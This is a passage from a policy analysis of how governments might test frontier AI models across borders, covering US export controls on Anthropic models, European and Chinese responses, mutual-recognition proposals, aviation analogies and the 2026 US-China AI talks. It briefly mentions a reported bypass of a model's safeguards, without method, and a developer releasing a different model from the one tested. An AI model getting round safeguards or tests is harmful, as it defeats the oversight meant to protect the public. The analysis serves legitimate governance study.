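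The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the concern with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other available models posed the same risks. The controls lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 came back first, for approved American organisations only, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after Anthropic added safeguards.

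According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal basis was novel in treating an AI model itself as covered by export law and in treating giving someone access to it as an export. On this theory, the US government could cut off any foreign customer of an American AI service without a new law.

European politicians responded within days. A Commission spokesman said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", and Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, warned against relying on technology that a foreign government could turn off overnight, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Some allied governments also had a practical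 grievance, because they had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

Other developers saw an opportunity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements a response to the order. That may be true of the marketing, but Z.ai must have begun training GLM-5.2 long before. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which they also mention, had already built models on Qwen in 2025. The order probably strengthened an existing trend towards open models.

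A government that tests a foreign model gains another means of control. A French minister could reasonably ask what would happen if Mistral submitted a model and American officials found a flaw they considered dangerous. American export rules cover goods and software located in the United States, so an unpublished French model might come under them once a copy reached an American server. Washington could not take away the copy in Paris, but it might restrict what the testers could send back, including their findings.

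But allies still want the best American models. At the G7 summit in France that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". A government that wanted that access might encourage its developers to take an American test. CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw it at any time, which makes it a weak basis for a lasting arrangement.

### American complaints about European rules

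The United States would also be asking Europe to accept American regulation of European companies, though it objects when Europe regulates American ones. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. The same month, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines. After the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025, the US Trade Representative listed European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

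American officials argue that the European rules single out American companies, because the rules' size thresholds cover few others. An American test based on a model's abilities would be easier to defend as neutral, but it would be more intrusive than the AI Act, because France's Mistral would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. European officials could answer with Washington's own argument that governments should not hold back other countries' companies.

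France also has a blocking law, the 1968 statute at issue in *Aérospatiale*. It forbids companies to give foreign authorities information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Prosecutions have been very rare, and American courts have generally ordered disclosure despite the law. Still, Mistral's lawyers would probably want the French government's agreement before sending an unreleased model to Washington.

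### Which response is most likely

If the United States demanded unreleased weights from Chinese developers, the evidence suggests this order of likelihood for Beijing's response:

| Response | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | Two orders against EU investigations in about three months, and draft export controls on leading models | Both orders concerned information held in China, not tests of a product |
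| 2. Retaliation | Measures against American companies in June and August 2026 | Few are clearly tied to a particular American decision on AI |
| 3. Compliance | The 2022 audit protocol, and the ministry's statement about host countries' laws | Beijing gave way on audits to protect companies it wanted to keep on American exchanges |
| 4. Copying the rule | A filing system that could easily include tests of dangerous abilities | China has its own reasons to add them, whatever Washington does |

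Prohibition comes first because Beijing has little to lose from it. It might not need a public order, since the Ministry of Commerce could decline to approve the export. Z.ai would then lose some American sales, which are probably small, and could blame the government.

China often retaliates, but usually against a broad set of targets. On 22 June the finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. CMS reports that on 5 August the Ministry of Commerce banned dealings with seven American entities, tightened controls on drone parts bound for the United States and began a security investigation into imported office machines. If Washington excluded all Chinese models regardless of test results, China would be more likely to retaliate than simply to forbid testing, because there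 would be no required test for it to forbid.

If the test were narrower, and CAISI examined only published weights or bought access to the API, Beijing would have nothing to block and Z.ai would have to do little to comply. The Chinese government might still complain, but it has let CAISI's assessments of GLM go ahead, and it has no obvious way to prevent the next one while the weights are public.

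American allies would most likely comply, but with conditions. They share many American concerns about cyberattacks, and their developers need American customers more than Z.ai does. They would probably ask for limits on what the testers could keep and for a promise that a test would not lead to another sudden cut-off. The EU would have less need to copy the rule, because the Commission can already evaluate American models and take them off the European market.

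## Mutual recognition and international testing

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests or approvals. If a Chinese laboratory tested GLM and the United States accepted the result, Z.ai could avoid most of its legal trouble in Beijing. Other proposals would give the job to an international body. They differ mainly in who would test GLM and what would happen to a country that did not take part.

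### Google's plan and Thomas's version

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), much like the body Hassabis described a month later. Under the proposal, other governments would ideally sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that models the FARO had verified "would be automatically verified in reciprocal jurisdictions". Google hopes these agreements will let the FARO set the global benchmark.

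Under that wording, passing the American tests would give access to the French market, but Google doesn't say whether passing the French tests would give access to the American one. The word "reciprocity" suggests that it would.

A regulator in a partner country such as Korea would also have to accept an audit's verdict without reading the reasons for it, because the audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence to protect trade secrets and security findings. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, and the developer would attest to this before each major release. Audits against shared technical standards would come later.

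Thomas sees reciprocity as the lasting replacement for his domestic scheme for foreign models. He credits Google with the idea, but in his version each country tests its own firms' models and recognises other countries' approvals.

The two versions would assign GLM different testers. Under Google's wording, Z.ai would have to satisfy the American body before launching in the United States, unless China became a partner and the agreement worked both ways. Under Thomas's version, a Chinese authority would test GLM. The weights and training records could then stay in China, and *H*, the cost at home and from disclosure, would fall sharply. In the earlier example, Z.ai chose to submit when *H* was zero.

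In return, the United States would give up testing the model itself. China's existing assessment mostly measures what a chatbot will say, so China would have to add tests of hacking and biology before its results were much worth recognising. The two governments would also have to decide which country's firm counts as the maker of a derivative model. For example, Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2 on a Chinese base model, and Thomas's rule would apparently assign it to the American tester.

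### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum rules for frontier AI and could reliably enforce them. The country's own regulator would deal with developers, so international inspectors would not need to enter Z.ai's offices unless China asked them to.

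Trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. The organisation could eventually make these bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments normally have to agree to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the burden to the others. Under this condition, punishment would be the default unless governments agreed to waive it.

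If China held a certificate, its approval of GLM would be enough. Without one, the ban would affect far more than Z.ai. Siemens is reportedly building Qwen into its product-design software, so the ban, read literally, might require the United States to turn away a German machine because an engineer had used a Chinese model to design it. Few governments would enforce the ban that strictly. Trager and colleagues also concede that software would be harder to control than goods.

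But the threat to goods and chips is also the plan's main strength. Beijing is unlikely to change its policy to save Z.ai's American subscriptions, but a threat to Chinese exports might get its attention, as the threat of delisting did in 2022. The risk is that China would retaliate. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. If that group left out China, Beijing would probably treat it as a trade bloc.

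### Altman's forum and a neutral agency

Altman relies more on rewards. In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, he proposed an American-led forum of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards and analyse models' abilities and risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". China might be able to join. In May, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying China could "potentially participate" in a global body.

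The offer would appeal to a country without strong models of its own. It would appeal less to China, which has them. It would also be awkward for the United States, because it would give Z.ai authorised access to the models it allegedly copied. OpenAI would presumably still forbid distillation, so the access would be much less useful to Z.ai.

Free Chinese models also make the offer less attractive to everyone else. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a government that disliked the forum's rules could download GLM instead. And after the June order against Anthropic, no foreign government can be sure that following the rules will get it access.

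Brookings argues that an AI standard would need penalties too, and takes its examples from finance, where governments turned two nominally voluntary sets of standards into real obligations. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering, and countries that ignored them risked a blacklist that damaged their access to financial markets. National regulators enforced the Basel Committee's rules on bank capital.

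A Just Security article on regulating Chinese models proposes that "a neutral, technical international agency", rather than Washington, might eventually assess all models, and that every government would defer to the results. China would help build the agency and write its standards. A pass would then count in many countries, which would raise *B*, the benefit to Z.ai outside the United States, and the NSA would not have to see the model.

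A neutral agency would still face legal obstacles. China's draft export controls would apply to unreleased weights sent to Geneva, just as they would to weights sent to Washington. The agency also couldn't use the classified American cyber tests, because its Chinese staff would see them.

| Proposal | Who would test GLM | Pressure on a country that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The American body, unless China became a partner | Its developers need American approval to enter the US market |
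| Thomas | A Chinese authority, once the two countries recognise each other | The United States keeps testing its models |
| Trager and colleagues | A Chinese regulator, if China is certified | Import bans, possibly chip bans |
| Altman | Not settled, though the forum would analyse models | No access to American models and markets |
| Just Security | The international agency | Exclusion wherever a government requires a pass |

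### What aviation regulators take on trust

Altman uses aviation as a model, as do Trager and colleagues. Countries have accepted one another's aircraft approvals for decades, and the system works because several authorities each check a different part.

When Boeing designs an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design and test results, then certifies the aircraft type. European regulators concentrate on unusual features and on points where European rules differ, and accept the FAA's findings on most of the rest. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits whether each country has adequate laws, licensing and oversight, but doesn't certify aircraft itself.

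| Authority | What it checks | What it takes on trust | Equivalent for GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's home country | Design, testing and production | Much of the maker's own data | A Chinese regulator |
| Importing country | Unusual features and differences in rules | Most of the home regulator's findings | CAISI |
| Airline's home country | Maintenance and crews | The approved design | A regulator of hosts and deployers |
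| ICAO | Each country's laws and oversight | Decisions on particular aircraft | The organisation Trager and colleagues propose |

China already accepts the principle of mutual recognition in aviation. Trager and colleagues point out that its law recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if they were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. Other countries have been slower to recognise Chinese certificates. The United States and China agreed in 2017 on procedures for relying on parts of each other's aircraft approvals, but the C919, China's rival to Boeing's and Airbus's short-haul airliners, began carrying passengers in 2023 with only a Chinese certificate.

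A country that no longer trusts another's oversight can act alone. The FAA checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country falls short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until September 2023, however well they ran their own fleets. Britain acted even faster in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian charter flight that had left there crashed in the Sinai desert.

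Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, tested foreign regulators' trust in the FAA. Investigators found that the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Europe followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not fly passengers on it again until January 2023.

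An AI agreement would need a similar right to suspend recognition immediately, but using that right would achieve less. Every airliner has an owner and a registration number and needs runways, so regulators could ground the whole MAX fleet in days. If a Chinese testing laboratory wrongly passed a model, the United States could only stop American hosts from offering it.

Aviation regulators also have far more time and better measurements. They take years to certify an airliner that will fly for decades, while Z.ai replaces its models within months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Two governments that wanted to rely on each other's results would have to agree on the test settings as well as the questions, since the settings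 ruined Japan's first test of GLM-5.3.

### Why Amodei wants China included

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so testers have to find dangerous abilities before release. If only the United States tested models, an attacker could use one from a country that doesn't. Amodei therefore argues in his July post for Anthropic that "even the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) would have to take part.

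Amodei thinks China might agree because of biological weapons. He fears that capable models could help people quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available materials. Defence takes several years even in the best case, he writes, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. A pandemic could reach China whoever started it, so Beijing has its own reason to keep this ability out of open models, including Chinese ones.

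This is a good argument for a narrow agreement. Neither side would gain much by secretly letting a developer publish a model that helps people make pandemic viruses. An agreement on hacking may be harder to reach. Chinese security firms already use GLM to find software flaws, and both governments may value a model's hacking ability too much to let the other examine it.

Shared danger gives China a reason to test its models, but not necessarily to show Americans the results. China could act alone, for example by using its draft export controls to withhold a model that failed. That might be enough for the United States if the Chinese tests were good.

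A first agreement could therefore be small. Both countries would use the same biological tests, each would test its own models before anyone published the weights, and they would exchange only the results.

### Verification, secrecy and military models

Inspectors can walk around an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders rarely see the data centres where developers train frontier models. SiliconANGLE therefore calls enforcement the open question in Altman's plan. This lack of access is a serious problem for any limit on training. It matters less for pre-release tests of open-weight models, because the United States can download the model after release and repeat the test.

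Suppose that CAISI retested half of the models a Chinese laboratory had passed, and recognised a wrong result 80% of the time. It would then have a 40% chance of catching each wrong pass, and about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of catching at least one of three. A careless or dishonest laboratory would probably soon lose its reputation, but a dangerous model it had passed would already be public when CAISI found the mistake.

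The developer could also publish a different version from the one the laboratory tested. To prevent this, the laboratory could publish the fingerprint of the file it tested, so that anyone could check the download against it. That wouldn't help with a closed model such as GLM-5.4, because customers never see the file.

The need for secrecy is a reason against international testing. Nguyen and his co-authors warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". An international agency might be even more vulnerable, because its own member states could use it to spy. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is partly why they leave inspections to national regulators. But foreigners have less reason to believe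 a country's test results when it keeps the tests to itself.

None of the five proposals would cover military models. Trager and colleagues leave out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI and arms control to take longer. Their plan would not cover the secret Chinese military models that Amodei fears most. They suggest exploring a registry of AI chips, which might reveal a large hidden cluster, but China would have to register the chips that Huawei makes at home. The United States would probably want an exemption for its own military models too.

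Each side also distrusts the other's laboratories. A Chinese tester would answer to a government that wants Chinese models to succeed abroad, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List. Nguyen and his co-authors also expect American allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

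Joint tests might help. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI could similarly test a published version of GLM with a Chinese laboratory. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or a classified test, and both would learn whether they could get the same score.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, just before President Xi's state visit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed warning each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

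Both governments then agreed in writing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House version, which uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". Stan reports that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) still calls the subject AI. Neither text defines an incident or mentions testing models, recognising each other's results or building a joint agency.

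In a later speech, on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

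| Subject | Source of the commitment | Is model testing included? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | Not mentioned |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | Not mentioned |
| Assessing models before deployment | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Yes, but only as a topic |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press report on the Shenzhen summit, 19 November | Unclear, as nobody has defined them |
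| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | No |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement on guardrails. The claim that the leaders also agreed to involve humans in military AI decisions rests on Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. This commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so even if both sides keep to it, it would not lead to laboratory testing of military models.

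The two presidents also disagreed publicly about how far to cooperate. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to work together on safety. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had already written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position is hard to reconcile with a certifying organisation or a neutral agency. It fits better with Thomas's version of reciprocity, in which each government keeps its own laboratory and decides whose results to accept.

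Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on testing would more likely come from the two countries' own dialogue.
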